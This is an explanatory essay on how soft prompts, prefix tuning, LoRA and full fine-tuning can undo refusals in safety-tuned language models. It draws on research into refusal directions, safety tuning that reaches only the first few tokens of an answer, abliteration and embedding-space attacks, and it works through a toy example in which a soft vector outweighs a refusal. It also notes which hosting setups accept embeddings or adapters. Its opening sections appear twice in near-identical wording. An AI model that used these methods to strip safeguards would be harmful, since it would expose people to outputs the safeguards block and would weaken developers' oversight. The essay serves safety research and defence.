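# Soft prompts and fine-tuning as ways to undo refusals in safety-tuned language models

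## Refusals, safety tuning and soft prompts

A soft prompt is a short sequence of learned vectors fed into a language model together with the text of a request. It does not change the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns input into output. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) introduced the method at Google in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* as an efficient way to adapt one large model to many tasks. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) used soft prompts to get models to answer requests they had been trained to refuse. Fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the weights, can have the same effect. A defender who compares a model's weights with the approved copy can detect fine-tuning but not a soft prompt, because a soft prompt changes only the input.

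### Tokens, embeddings and weights

A tokenizer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each with its number in that vocabulary. The language model uses this number to look up a row in a table. The row is the token's embedding, a vector of a few thousand numbers, and everything after the look-up is arithmetic on vectors. *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (Shrivastava and Holtzman, 2025) summarizes the remaining steps. Each layer adds something to the vector at each position, first by attention, which brings in information from other positions, and then by a small neural network that works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

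The look-up table has one row per token, so ordinary text can produce only as many different input vectors as the vocabulary has entries. The layers above can process any vector, whether or not it matches a row of the table, and soft prompts depend on this. The documentation for vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, makes the same point about these layers in *Prompt Embedding Inputs*.

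A model's weights are the numbers in its embedding table and in the matrices of its layers. Even a small modern model has several billion of them. During pretraining, the developer runs the model over a very large body of text and adjusts the weights a little at a time to make it better at predicting the next token. This produces a base model, which continues text and has not learned to refuse anything. Developers then train it further to follow instructions, and usually to refuse some of them.

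### What safety tuning teaches

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest form of safety tuning, in which the developer fine-tunes the model on harmful requests paired with refusals. Many developers add reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that people or other models rate well. The training examples contain harmful cues and harmless phrases that happen to appear alongside them, and the model learns to refuse in response to both. Xue and colleagues use this to explain why safety-tuned models so often refuse innocent questions. It is also a first reason to think that refusals might be easy to disturb, because a response that depends on cues in the input could change when the input changes.

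An instruction-tuned model is not necessarily safety-tuned. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) tests officially released instruction-tuned models on a benchmark of clearly harmful requests. One of the models, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, complied with about 70% of the requests without any attack. A high success rate against such a model is weak evidence that an attack can undo refusals, since there was little refusal to remove.

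### Why a refusal does not show that the knowledge is missing

Models refuse requests for at least two reasons, either because they lack the information, as when a question is about a person who doesn't exist, or because they have learned that the request is off limits. The two kinds of refusal can look nearly identical. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for a difference inside the model. They built 213 sets of four matched prompts. Each set had one prompt about something fictional or unsupported, one about something real but sensitive, and an answerable variant of each. For each kind of refusal, they subtracted the model's internal activations on the answerable prompt from those on the matching refused prompt, then averaged the differences over all the sets to get a "refusal direction".

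The similarity between the two directions peaked between 0.70 and 0.79 in the six models tested, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. But a simple classifier trained to recognise safety refusals also recognised knowledge refusals with 80 to 86% accuracy, while one trained on knowledge refusals managed only 58 to 63% on safety refusals, not far above chance. Son and colleagues conclude that the decision to refuse forms first, through a mechanism both kinds share, and that the grounds for refusing become distinct mostly in the upper layers. They kept only prompts that all six models handled as intended, so the two kinds may be harder to separate on less clear-cut requests. Someone who sees only the reply still has no reliable way to tell the two kinds apart.

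Shrivastava and Holtzman looked for the withheld knowledge in models' internal activations. They took three open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download and run) and asked questions that such models tend to refuse, such as the average IQ of a country's population. They used jailbreak prompts, which are written to get past refusals, to make the models answer with a number. They also gave each model an innocuous sentence that only mentioned the country, recorded the internal activations, and fitted a linear regression to predict the number from those activations. In the largest model, with 9 billion weights, the regression's predictions correlated with the jailbroken answers at around 0.7 for most questions and above 0.9 for some. Correlations were lower in the two smaller models, though many were still near 0.6.

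Regressions fitted on the base models, which had never learned to refuse, often worked on the instruction-tuned versions too. This suggests that the tuning left the old representation in place and only blocked its expression. The transfer worked best for countries and often failed for political figures and invented names. Most of these questions have no accepted true answer, so the regressions recover the number a model would give, whether or not it is right. I would not extend the finding to the multi-step technical knowledge that worries people most, which is very different from a single disputed statistic.

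## Refusals, safety tuning and soft prompts

A soft prompt is a short sequence of learned vectors that goes into a language model together with the text of a request. It leaves the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, unchanged. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) introduced the method as an efficient way to adapt one large model to many tasks. *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) used the same sort of vectors to get answers from models whose developers had trained them to refuse. Fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the weights, can have the same effect. Comparing a model's weights with the approved copy can reveal fine-tuning but not a soft prompt, which changes only the input.

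### Tokens, embeddings and weights

A program called a tokenizer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each with its number in that vocabulary. The model uses this number to look up the token's embedding, a vector of a few thousand numbers, in a table. Everything after the look-up is arithmetic on vectors. *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (Shrivastava and Holtzman, 2025) briefly describes the remaining steps. Each layer adds something to the vector at each position, first by attention, which brings in information from other positions, and then by a small neural network that works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It picks one, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

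The look-up table has one row per token, so ordinary text can produce only as many different input vectors as the vocabulary has entries. But the layers above multiply and add whatever vector they receive, whether or not it matches a row of the table. *Prompt Embedding Inputs*, in the documentation for vLLM, a program for running language models, makes this point. Soft prompts depend entirely on the layers accepting vectors that are not in the table.

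The weights are the numbers in the embedding table and in all the matrices in the layers. Even a small modern model has several billion of them. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over a very large body of text and adjusts the weights a little at a time to make it better at predicting the next token. The result is a base model, which continues text and has not been trained to refuse. Developers then train it further to follow instructions, and usually to refuse some of them.

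### What safety tuning teaches

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest form of safety tuning, in which the developer fine-tunes the model on harmful requests paired with refusals. Many developers add reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that people or other models rate well. The training examples contain harmless phrases as well as harmful cues, and the model learns to refuse on both. Xue and colleagues use this to explain why safety-tuned models also refuse innocent questions. This is also a first reason to think that refusals might be easy to disturb, because a response that depends on cues in the input could change when the input changes.

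An instruction-tuned model is not necessarily safety-tuned. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) tested officially released instruction-tuned models on a benchmark of clearly harmful requests, and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with about 70% of them. A high success rate against such a model is weak evidence that an attack removes refusals, because the model already complies with most harmful requests without it.

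### Why a refusal does not show that the knowledge is missing

Models refuse for at least two reasons. They may lack the information, as when a question concerns a person who doesn't exist, or they may have learned that the request is off limits. The replies can look nearly identical. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, looked for a difference inside the model. They built 213 sets of four matched prompts: one that asks about something fictional or unsupported, one that asks about something real but sensitive, and an answerable variant of each. For each kind of refusal, they subtracted the model's internal activations on the answerable prompt from those on the matching refused prompt, then averaged the differences over all the sets to get a "refusal direction".

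The two directions were close, with a similarity that peaked between 0.70 and 0.79 in the six models, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. A simple classifier trained to recognise safety refusals also recognised knowledge refusals with 80 to 86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals recognised safety refusals with only 58 to 63% accuracy, not far above chance. Son and colleagues conclude that the model first commits to refusing, through a mechanism both kinds share, and that the reasons for refusing become distinct mostly in the upper layers. They kept only prompts that all six models handled as intended, so the two kinds may be harder to separate on messier requests. A reader who sees only the reply cannot reliably tell them apart.

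Shrivastava and Holtzman looked for the knowledge that models withhold when they refuse. They asked three open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) questions that such models tend to refuse, such as the average IQ of a country's population. They got the models to give a number by using jailbreak prompts, which are written prompts designed to get past refusals. They also gave each model an innocuous sentence that mentioned the country, recorded the internal activations, and fitted a linear regression to predict the jailbroken answer from those activations. In the largest model, with 9 billion weights, predictions and jailbroken answers correlated at around 0.7 for most questions and above 0.9 for some. Correlations were lower in the two smaller models, though many were still near 0.6.

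Regressions fitted on the base models, which don't refuse, sometimes also worked on the instruction-tuned versions. This is the more informative result because it suggests that the tuning left the old representation in place and only blocked its expression. The transfer worked best for countries and often failed for political figures and invented names. Most of these questions also have no accepted true answer, so the regressions recover the number a model would give, whether or not it is correct. The finding may not extend to multi-step technical knowledge, which is very different from a single disputed statistic.

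A refusal doesn't show that the model has the knowledge, either. The pretraining data may never have included it, or the developer may have tried to remove it afterwards, which researchers call unlearning. *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) tests unlearning by training the model again and repeating a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. If the score recovers, the unlearning probably suppressed the knowledge without erasing it, unless the new training data taught it again.

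### Soft prompts and the alternatives

A written prompt steers a model through its input and must consist of real tokens. Hugging Face's *Parameter efficient fine-tuning methods*, the documentation of a fine-tuning library, calls this a "hard prompt". A soft prompt consists of vectors that don't have to correspond to real tokens. If a request has *n* tokens and each embedding has *e* numbers, the embedding look-up turns the request into a grid of *n* rows and *e* columns. A soft prompt of *p* vectors is another grid, with *p* rows and *e* columns, and the two enter the model stacked as one input of *p* + *n* rows. Prompt tuning trains those *p* × *e* numbers to make the answers the trainer wants more probable. The model itself doesn't change during this training, so it is called a frozen model.

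Schwinn and colleagues, who call their version an embedding space attack, distinguish between individual and universal soft prompts. An individual soft prompt is trained for a single request, while a universal one is trained on many requests at once in the hope that it will also work on requests outside the training set.

People can't read a soft prompt. Lester and colleagues tried to interpret soft prompts by listing the vocabulary tokens nearest to each learned vector. The tokens nearest to a single vector were often closely related, such as "technology", "technologies" and "technological", but the sequence as a whole made little sense.

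Li and Liang (2021) published a closely related method, prefix tuning, a few months earlier in *Prefix-Tuning*. It also freezes the model and puts learned vectors in front of the request, but it supplies them at every layer instead of only at the input, which gives the trainer more control. Li and Liang rank real words as the least expressive option, free vectors at the input as more expressive, and free vectors at all layers as the most expressive.

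*LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) freezes an existing weight matrix *W* in the model and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product has the same shape as *W*. For an input *x*, the layer then computes *Wx* + *BAx*. The rank is the narrow dimension of *B* and *A*, and it controls how many numbers are trained. The model's owner can keep *B* and *A* in a separate file, called an adapter, or permanently add *BA* to *W*. The merged model has the same shape and speed as the original but different weights. Full fine-tuning instead updates every weight, which produces a new copy of the whole model.

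LoRA counts as fine-tuning here, even though the original matrices stay frozen during training, because it is an adapter. Lester and colleagues distinguish adapters, which change the function the network applies to its input, from prompt tuning, which leaves that function unchanged and adds to the input.

### Where prompt tuning came from

Soft prompts were originally meant to save storage. In 2021 the usual way to fit a model to a new task was to fine-tune it, so a company with fifty tasks had to store fifty full copies. Lester and colleagues worked with T5, a family of Google models with up to 11 billion weights, and showed that a five-vector prompt for the largest model had 20,480 numbers. One frozen model could serve every task, with a different small prompt for each.

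On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, prompt tuning did much worse than fine-tuning in small models, but the gap narrowed as models grew and closed at 11 billion weights. At that size, even a single learned vector gave strong results. Scale alone did not guarantee a match, though. Hu and colleagues tested GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on turning questions into database queries. Learned input vectors reached 63.1% accuracy, compared with 73.8% for full fine-tuning and at least 73.4% for LoRA.

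Neither experiment concerned refusals. Both trained on ordinary labelled datasets, which are usually much larger than the handful of examples an attacker might have, so they don't show how little data is enough to train a soft prompt.

### How big each one is

In a model with 7 billion weights and embeddings of 4,096 numbers, twenty soft vectors contain 20 × 4,096 = 81,920 numbers. At 16 bits (two bytes) per number, they take up 160 KiB, less than many photographs.

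For LoRA, assume rank 8 on two 4,096 by 4,096 attention matrices in each layer, 64 matrices in all. Each matrix needs a *B* and an *A* with 4,096 × 8 numbers apiece, so the total is 2 × 64 × 4,096 × 8 = 4,194,304. That is about 51 times as many numbers as the soft prompt has. The full model has about 85,000 times as many as the soft prompt.

| Method | What someone writes or trains | Where it sits | Learned numbers | Size at 16 bits |
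|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | Text | In the request | None | A few bytes per token |
| Soft prompt, 20 vectors | Vectors at the input | Small file, sent in with each request | 81,920 | 160 KiB |
| Prefix tuning, 20 positions | Vectors at all 32 layers | Small file, loaded alongside the model | about 2.6 million | 5 MiB |
| LoRA, rank 8 | Two thin matrices beside each of 64 attention matrices | Adapter file, or merged into the weights | about 4.2 million | 8 MiB, or the full model once merged |
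| Full fine-tuning | Every weight | New copy of the model | 7 billion | about 13 GiB |

The prefix figure uses Hu and colleagues' formula of one vector per position per layer. Versions that store a separate key and value for attention need twice as many vectors.

### What training requires, and who can do it

Training a soft prompt requires gradients, which measure how a small change to each number in the prompt would affect the probability of the wanted answer. Computing them means working backwards through all the model's layers, so the trainer needs the model's weights in memory even though they never change. Lialin, Deshpande and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Down to Scale Up*, point out that training a model in practice takes 12 to 20 times as much GPU memory as its weights alone, largely because each trained number needs a gradient and further bookkeeping. A soft prompt has only 81,920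 trained numbers, so it needs almost no memory for those gradients and bookkeeping.

The other requirement is a way to input vectors where the model would normally get text. Whether someone meets both requirements depends on how they access the model, and three kinds of access matter here.

Schwinn and colleagues note that an attacker with a downloaded model has complete access to its weights and activations, can work on consumer hardware, and never has to contact the developer's service. The attacker can also fine-tune the model. Hall, in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, links the growing popularity of Chinese open-weight models to the limits of safeguards that the developer controls. Those limits matter most when users run the model themselves.

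Hosts that run the model but accept vectors or adapters as well as text sit in between. A vLLM server accepts embeddings if its operator enables the feature. The documentation warns operators to enable it only for trusted users, but the stated reason is that badly shaped input may crash the server, not that embeddings could undo refusals. NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings* describes the same feature and gives ordinary reasons for using it, such as keeping the text of sensitive prompts off the server and reusing embeddings computed earlier. Together AI, a hosting company, lets customers upload their own LoRA adapter or a complete fine-tuned model. The host doesn't have to provide gradients for any of this. If it serves an open-weight model, a customer can train the vectors or weights on a private copy and submit the result.

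Most commercial chatbots and their programming interfaces are text-only, so they don't give users gradients or let them input vectors. A soft prompt can't be used against them in its original form, because in general no string of tokens produces its vectors. Some companies do offer fine-tuning, training a model on examples that the customer uploads while keeping the weights to themselves. OpenAI is restricting this service. It notified developers of changes to its self-serve fine-tuning on May 7, 2026, and a notice quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* gives existing active customers until January 6, 2027 to start new training jobs. Models that customers have already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the base model.

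## How a soft prompt is trained and what it can change in a frozen model

Prompt tuning uses the ordinary loop for training a neural network, but the updates go to the soft vectors instead of the weights.

### The training loop

The trainer starts with a few vectors, either random or copied from the embeddings of real words, and places them before the embedded request. The model processes the whole input and assigns a probability to each token of a target text, the response the trainer wants. A loss function turns those probabilities into a single number, the loss, which is high when the target is improbable. Backpropagation computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every entry in the soft vectors. The trainer shifts each entry slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process. *Skill Neologisms* (Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2026) uses this process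 with few additions to train soft vectors that are inserted into a model's vocabulary as new words.

The usual loss is cross-entropy. Write *S* for the soft prompt, *X* for the request and *Y* for the target, with tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₘ. Then

*L*(*S*; *X*, *Y*) = −[log *P*(*y*₁ | *S*, *X*) + log *P*(*y*₂ | *S*, *X*, *y*₁) + … + log *P*(*y*ₘ | *S*, *X*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₘ₋₁)]

Each term is the log-probability of one target token, given the soft prompt, the request and the target tokens before it. With natural logarithms, a token with probability 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the loss, one with probability 0.001 adds 6.9, and one with probability 1 adds nothing.

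An individual soft prompt is trained to minimise this loss for a single request. A low loss is weak evidence about what the model knows, because the trainer supplies the target text and the vectors may have stored it. In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) prove that one soft vector can hold a whole text in principle, by constructing a transformer that outputs any sequence of a given length when given the right vector. They also tested LLaMA-7B. Using each of its 32,000 vocabulary tokens alone as the prompt produced 24,426 different completions. Varying one soft vector produced 46,812 different ten-token sequences, and the search wasn't exhaustive. An answer is better evidence of the model's knowledge if the target covered only the opening words and the model produced the rest.

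For a universal soft prompt the trainer averages the loss over *k* requests, each with its own target:

*J*(*S*) = (1/*k*) × [*L*(*S*; *X*₁, *Y*₁) + *L*(*S*; *X*₂, *Y*₂) + … + *L*(*S*; *X*ₖ, *Y*ₖ)]

The result can work on requests outside the training set because the same *S* appears in every term. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so a change to *S* that only makes the particular words of one answer more likely gets a weight of 1/*k*, and the gradients from other requests may oppose it. A change that makes the model more likely to answer in general lowers every term, so its contributions add up. If refusals of different requests depend on a common mechanism, training will tend to find an *S* that affects it, and that *S* will also affect new requests that depend on the same mechanism.

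This outcome is not guaranteed. The 81,920 numbers in a twenty-vector soft prompt may be enough to fit a handful of targets one by one without acting on anything the requests have in common. The training loss looks equally good in both cases, so only a test on new requests can distinguish them.

### What a prefix does inside attention

An attention layer gives each position a weighted average of information from the positions it can draw on. It computes a score for each of them, and a function called softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. A soft vector at the front is one more candidate for a share. Petrov and colleagues work out what follows. Let *t* be the output at some position without the soft vector, *v* the information that the layer extracts from the soft vector, and *a* the share of attention that the soft vector receives. The new output is

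(1 − *a*) × *t* + *a* × *v*

All the attention shares within the request shrink by the same factor, 1 − *a*, so their proportions don't change. A word that received twice as much attention as another still does. The soft vector only adds a pull towards *v*, which is the same for every request.

A toy case shows how this could undo a refusal. Suppose one number, the refusal reading, measures how far the output leans towards refusing, and the model refuses when it is positive. A request on its own gives a reading of +2. The soft vector contributes −6. The combined reading is

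(1 − *a*) × 2 + *a* × (−6) = 2 − 8*a*

With a tenth of the attention on the soft vector, the reading is 1.2 and the model still refuses. The reading falls to zero at *a* = 0.25, and above that the model no longer refuses. The full request is still present, and its words keep the same weights relative to one another, but the soft vector now outweighs them.

These numbers are invented, and the threshold depends on both of them. If the request alone gives a reading of *h* and the soft vector contributes −*c*, the refusal flips when the soft vector's share of the attention, *a*, exceeds *h*/(*h* + *c*). For a request with a reading of +6, the same soft vector would need more than half the attention to flip the refusal. A soft vector that contributed −18 would need more than a tenth to flip the refusal of the original request.

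The share *a* comes from the softmax. Suppose the request has 30 tokens, each with a score of 0. A soft vector with score *s* receives a share of e^*s*/(e^*s* + 30), which reaches a quarter when *s* is about 2.3. With 300 tokens, *s* has to be about 4.6 to reach the same share. The score also depends on the position drawing the information, so the same soft vector gets a different share in different requests, and a universal soft prompt has to exceed the threshold in all of them.

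Training therefore has to give each soft vector both a high score and a useful *v*, and Petrov and colleagues suspect that the two compete. In theory, a longer prefix can do more than a short one, because *p* vectors can pull in any mixture of *p* directions, with a different mixture for each request. But in the trained prefixes they examined, attention was spread over the prefix in nearly the same way whatever the input, so most of that freedom went unused.

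This picture is exact only for a model's first layer, and real models have many. In the language models behind chatbots, each position draws only on earlier positions, so the request can't affect soft vectors placed before it, and they act as a fixed prefix in every layer. But the request's own positions enter the second layer with the first layer's pull already added, which can change how they attend to one another. Petrov and colleagues show that this change is still restricted. Each term the prefix adds to the attention score between two positions depends on at most one of them, while fine-tuning can rewrite how the two interact.

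The argument doesn't cover soft prompts that come after the request. Those vectors receive information from the request, so their effect can vary with what the user asked. Petrov and colleagues leave open whether this makes them more powerful. Limits proved for prefixes therefore may not apply to every soft prompt an attacker might use.

### Selecting a skill and adding a new one

The fixed pull of a learned prefix seems better suited to choosing among things a model can already do than to teaching it something new. Petrov and colleagues trained a very small, one-layer transformer to sort digits in ascending order, which it did correctly 91% of the time, and then tried to make it sort in descending order. Full fine-tuning reached 85% accuracy. A learned prefix reached 0%, because the model's attention still went to the smallest digits first and the prefix couldn't change that.

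A second model was trained on four tasks: sorting up, sorting down, adding one to each digit and adding two. Nothing in the input indicated which task applied, so the model got each right about a quarter of the time. A single learned vector for each task raised accuracy to between 90 and 98% by selecting a skill the model already had.

A prefix can sometimes get a model to combine skills in a way it wasn't trained to. In a deeper model with the same four skills, a prefix of twelve vectors reached 93% on sorting up and then adding one, a combination absent from training. But it reached only 1% on replacing each digit with the number of times it occurs in the sequence, which requires counting. LoRA reached 92% on the counting task with the same number of trained parameters, so a shortage of parameters doesn't explain the prefix's failure. These experiments used prefix tuning, which can do anything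 a soft prompt at the front can do. Such a soft prompt would therefore fail wherever prefix tuning did, and might also fail where prefix tuning succeeded.

*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) proves that there is a transformer whose behaviour a soft prompt can bring arbitrarily close to any reasonably smooth function from input sequences to output sequences. The proof divides the possible inputs and outputs into a grid, which leaves a finite number of functions. It numbers them and constructs a network in which the prompt supplies the number of the function to run. Ten grid points already give 10¹⁰ functions, and a useful grid would need vastly more. The prompt is still selecting among functions the network already contains, and pretraining doesn't produce a network that contains them all.

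For an ordinary single-layer transformer, Wang and colleagues construct small datasets that no soft prompt can fit, however long it is. The examples in each dataset share a token, and at that token the soft prompt pulls in the same direction every time, so it can't produce the different outputs the examples require. The proof assumes that the attention matrices have full rank and places some conditions on the small network that follows attention. Wang and colleagues also show that to fit *n* examples through one layer, a soft prompt needs a number of trained parameters at least proportional to *n*, while for LoRA a number proportional to *n* is enough. The first result is a lower bound and the second an upper bound, so they don't prove that LoRA always needs fewer parameters.

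For deeper transformers, they give conditions under which a soft prompt can fit only functions that never send two inputs to the same output. This doesn't rule out a universal soft prompt that gets the same agreeable opening from many requests, because the theorem concerns exact matches between continuous vectors. A language model only has to make the right token more probable than the others, and many different vectors do that equally well.

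Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, use coin flips to give what I think is the clearest account of what a prompt can and can't do in a frozen model. They treat a pretrained model as a predictor that has learned many tasks and uses the context as evidence about which one it faces. A prompt adds evidence, and in theory some prompt will make the predictor optimal if the target is a single task that pretraining covered. Their small networks learned to predict flips from coins of every possible bias, and the first target was a single coin that lands heads 20% of the time. A prompt of six soft vectors made the predictor optimal for that coin, but none of the 64 possible sequences of six real flips did.

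After *h* heads in *n* real flips, the ideal predictor for coins of unknown bias gives heads a probability of (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2). One head in six flips gives 25% and no heads gives 12.5%, so no six-flip prompt gives 20%. The prediction after any such prompt will also change as new flips arrive. Soft vectors can put the network into a state between those that real flips produce.

The second target was a mixture in which half the sequences came from a coin that lands heads 20% of the time and half from one that lands heads 80% of the time. No soft prompt of six or 25 vectors reached optimal performance on it. Full fine-tuning did, and so did LoRA on the transformer.

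The reason is that this task requires the predictor to update differently on evidence. The ideal predictor for the mixture starts with a 50% chance of heads. One head moves it to 68%, since that head is four times as likely to have come from the second coin, and no run of heads can take it above 80%. A predictor that allows for every bias behaves similarly at first, moving to 67% after one head, but ten heads in a row take it to 92%. Real flips in the prompt can't repair this, because they narrow the range of likely biases around one value, while the task requires exactly two to remain possible. For example, a prompt of fifty heads and fifty tails would concentrate the predictor's probability on coins that are close to fair, and one more head would then move its prediction only to 50.5%.

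Strictly, that argument covers only prompts made of real tokens. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that soft vectors can put a network into states that no tokens produce, and that the limits of this are unclear. They also trained soft prompts for a transformer with random weights. It came close to optimal on the coin tasks, though its performance dropped quickly on sequences longer than those used for tuning. This network had no skills to select, so selection can't fully explain the result. The experiments used 256,000 sequences for tuning, so they don't show what tuning on a few examples can do.

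Berthon and colleagues find that soft prompts can add more new skills than the sorting experiments suggest. They trained separate soft vectors for separate skills, including operations on digit sequences, and could then combine vectors that had never been trained together. They describe this as adding skills without changing weights, but their informal condition is that the new task mustn't be too different from those in pretraining, so that the weights already contain the circuits it needs. Ordinary words can also select skills a model already has. Several open-weight models did better on the logical operation XOR when the prompt named it than when the prompt described it. Naming the operation didn't help for XNOR, a word about fifteen times rarer in recent text.

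Getting a model to answer a refused question is relatively easy for a soft prompt if the model already has the knowledge. Pretraining supplied the content, and instruction tuning made answering questions the normal response, so the soft prompt only has to change which response the model gives. Petrov and colleagues base this conclusion on the success of adversarial written prompts, which they take as a sign that alignment methods mask undesirable skills without removing them. If the model lacks the knowledge, these results suggest that a soft prompt placed before the input is a poor way to supply it and that fine-tuning is more likely to work. But the evidence comes from toy models, and Genewein and colleagues concede that it is hard to say what counts as new for a large model whose pretraining data is only partly known.

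### The first few tokens of the answer

Changing the response is even easier if the refusal depends on a small part of it. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2025) compared the safety-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their base versions. On a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions, the tuned models began about 96% of their responses with one or two stock phrases, such as "I cannot" or "I am unable".

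Qi and colleagues then forced the base models to begin their answers with such phrases. Without a forced opening, base Llama-2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. The rate fell to 16.4% when its answer had to start with "I cannot", and to 2.1% with "I apologize, but I cannot". For base Gemma, the three rates were 85.4%, 8.7% and 1.0%. In ordinary text, an apology for refusing is rarely followed by help, so a model trained only to continue text will usually continue a refusal as a refusal. Safety tuning can therefore get most of its effect by changing the first few tokens of an answer.

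Researchers tested whether safety tuning in practice takes the shortcut of changing mainly the first few tokens of a response. They fed tuned and base models the same harmful answers and compared the models' predictions at each token using KL divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The divergence was high at the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. They also made the tuned models continue from the opening of a harmful answer, and the share of harmful continuations rose quickly from near zero to more than half as the opening got longer.

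One explanation is that the usual training doesn't teach a model to stop partway through a harmful answer. People who write example refusals don't start them with half a harmful answer. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own responses, and once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening that it could learn to recover from.

When a safety-tuned model is trained with cross-entropy to give agreeable answers, the loss is concentrated in the first few tokens. Suppose the model gives the first token of an agreeable answer a probability of 0.001 and each later token a probability of 0.5. The first token then adds about as much to the loss as the next ten together. Qi and colleagues observed this pattern in fine-tuning, where both the loss and the gradients were largest at the first few tokens. Soft prompts trained on the same kind of target would probably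 show the same pattern, since they are trained to reduce the same loss, but Qi and colleagues didn't measure this. Text attacks that search for an adversarial suffix already exploit the pattern, since the suffix is commonly optimized only to make an agreeable opening likely.

The two model families date from 2023 and 2024. The shallowness of their safety tuning results from how developers trained them, so other models needn't share it. Qi and colleagues extended the effect of safety tuning further into the answer by adding training examples that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals.

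### The refusal direction

The toy case assumed a refusal reading. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues found something close to it in 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion weights (*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, 2024). As in Son and colleagues' work, the direction is a difference between average activations, here between those for harmful and harmless requests. Scaling it to length 1 gives a vector *r*. The reading of any activation *x* is the dot product *x*·*r*, which measures how far *x* points along *r*.

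Researchers test the direction by removing it and by adding it. To remove it, they replace *x* with

*x* − (*x*·*r*)*r*

which sets the reading to zero and leaves everything perpendicular to *r* unchanged. To add it, they replace *x* with *x* + *αr* for some positive number *α*. In all 13 models, removal stopped most refusals of harmful requests, and addition produced refusals of harmless ones. Building the removal into the weights permanently is one form of abliteration. In the toy case, removal would take the reading from 2 to 0, while a soft vector with enough attention could push it below zero.

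Arditi and colleagues also examined an adversarial suffix, a written string that gets a particular model to comply, though they studied only one suffix on one model. The suffix suppressed the refusal direction and shifted attention from the request to itself. This is the same process as in the toy case, but with real tokens in place of soft vectors.

Later work has complicated the idea of a single refusal direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) estimated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, from hate speech to questions too incomplete to answer, in three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. In Gemma 2, most pairs of directions had similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some were almost perpendicular. These pairs were less alike than the directions for safety and knowledge refusals that Son and colleagues compared.

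Adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect. Refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together, and the directions differed mainly in wording, with some producing moral objections and others confusion. At the strengths used for the main results, the models refused almost everything, so any two directions would look alike. The runs at lower strengths are more informative, and they followed broadly the same trade-off.

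The directions differed more when they were removed. Removing a direction estimated from general safety refusals eliminated 1.8% to 14.1% of the refusals in a common test pool, depending on the model. Removing one estimated from a mixture of all 11 kinds eliminated 69.5% to 87.1%. Joad and colleagues conclude that refusals share a core but also have parts specific to each kind. They found the same pattern with sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into a few features from a long learned list. Some features were active in every kind of refusal, and many more in only one or a few. A universal soft prompt trained on one narrow kind of request might likewise miss what the others have in common, but nobody in this work trained one to test this.

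In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), Wollschläger and colleagues searched Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models for groups of perpendicular directions that control refusal and whose positive combinations all control it too. These combinations form a cone, and the researchers found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. There may therefore be several ways to suppress a refusal, and blocking one may leave others open. Twenty soft vectors could in principle act along all five dimensions, but the trained prefixes that Petrov and colleagues examined made little use of such freedom.

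### Tests on soft prompts themselves

The most direct evidence that soft prompts can move a model along a refusal direction comes from a defence described in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (2024). Zheng, Yin and colleagues first studied written safety prompts, which tell a model to avoid harmful answers, in eight chat models with 7 billion weights each. The models' activations already separated harmful from harmless requests without a safety prompt, and adding one didn't noticeably improve the separation. The prompt moved the activations for both kinds of request towards refusal, which is why safety prompts also make models refuse harmless questions.

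They then turned the safety prompt into a soft prompt, starting from the embeddings of its words, and trained it on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. The loss rewarded the soft prompt for moving the activations of harmful requests along an estimated refusal direction and those of harmless requests the opposite way. A further term discouraged changes to the rest of the activation. The loss used no target text. On two benchmarks outside the training data, average compliance with harmful requests fell from about 10% with the written safety prompt to about 1.5%, and refusals of new harmless requests fell from 7.1% to 2.0%. Without the part of the loss that used the refusal direction, most of the improvement on harmful requests disappeared.

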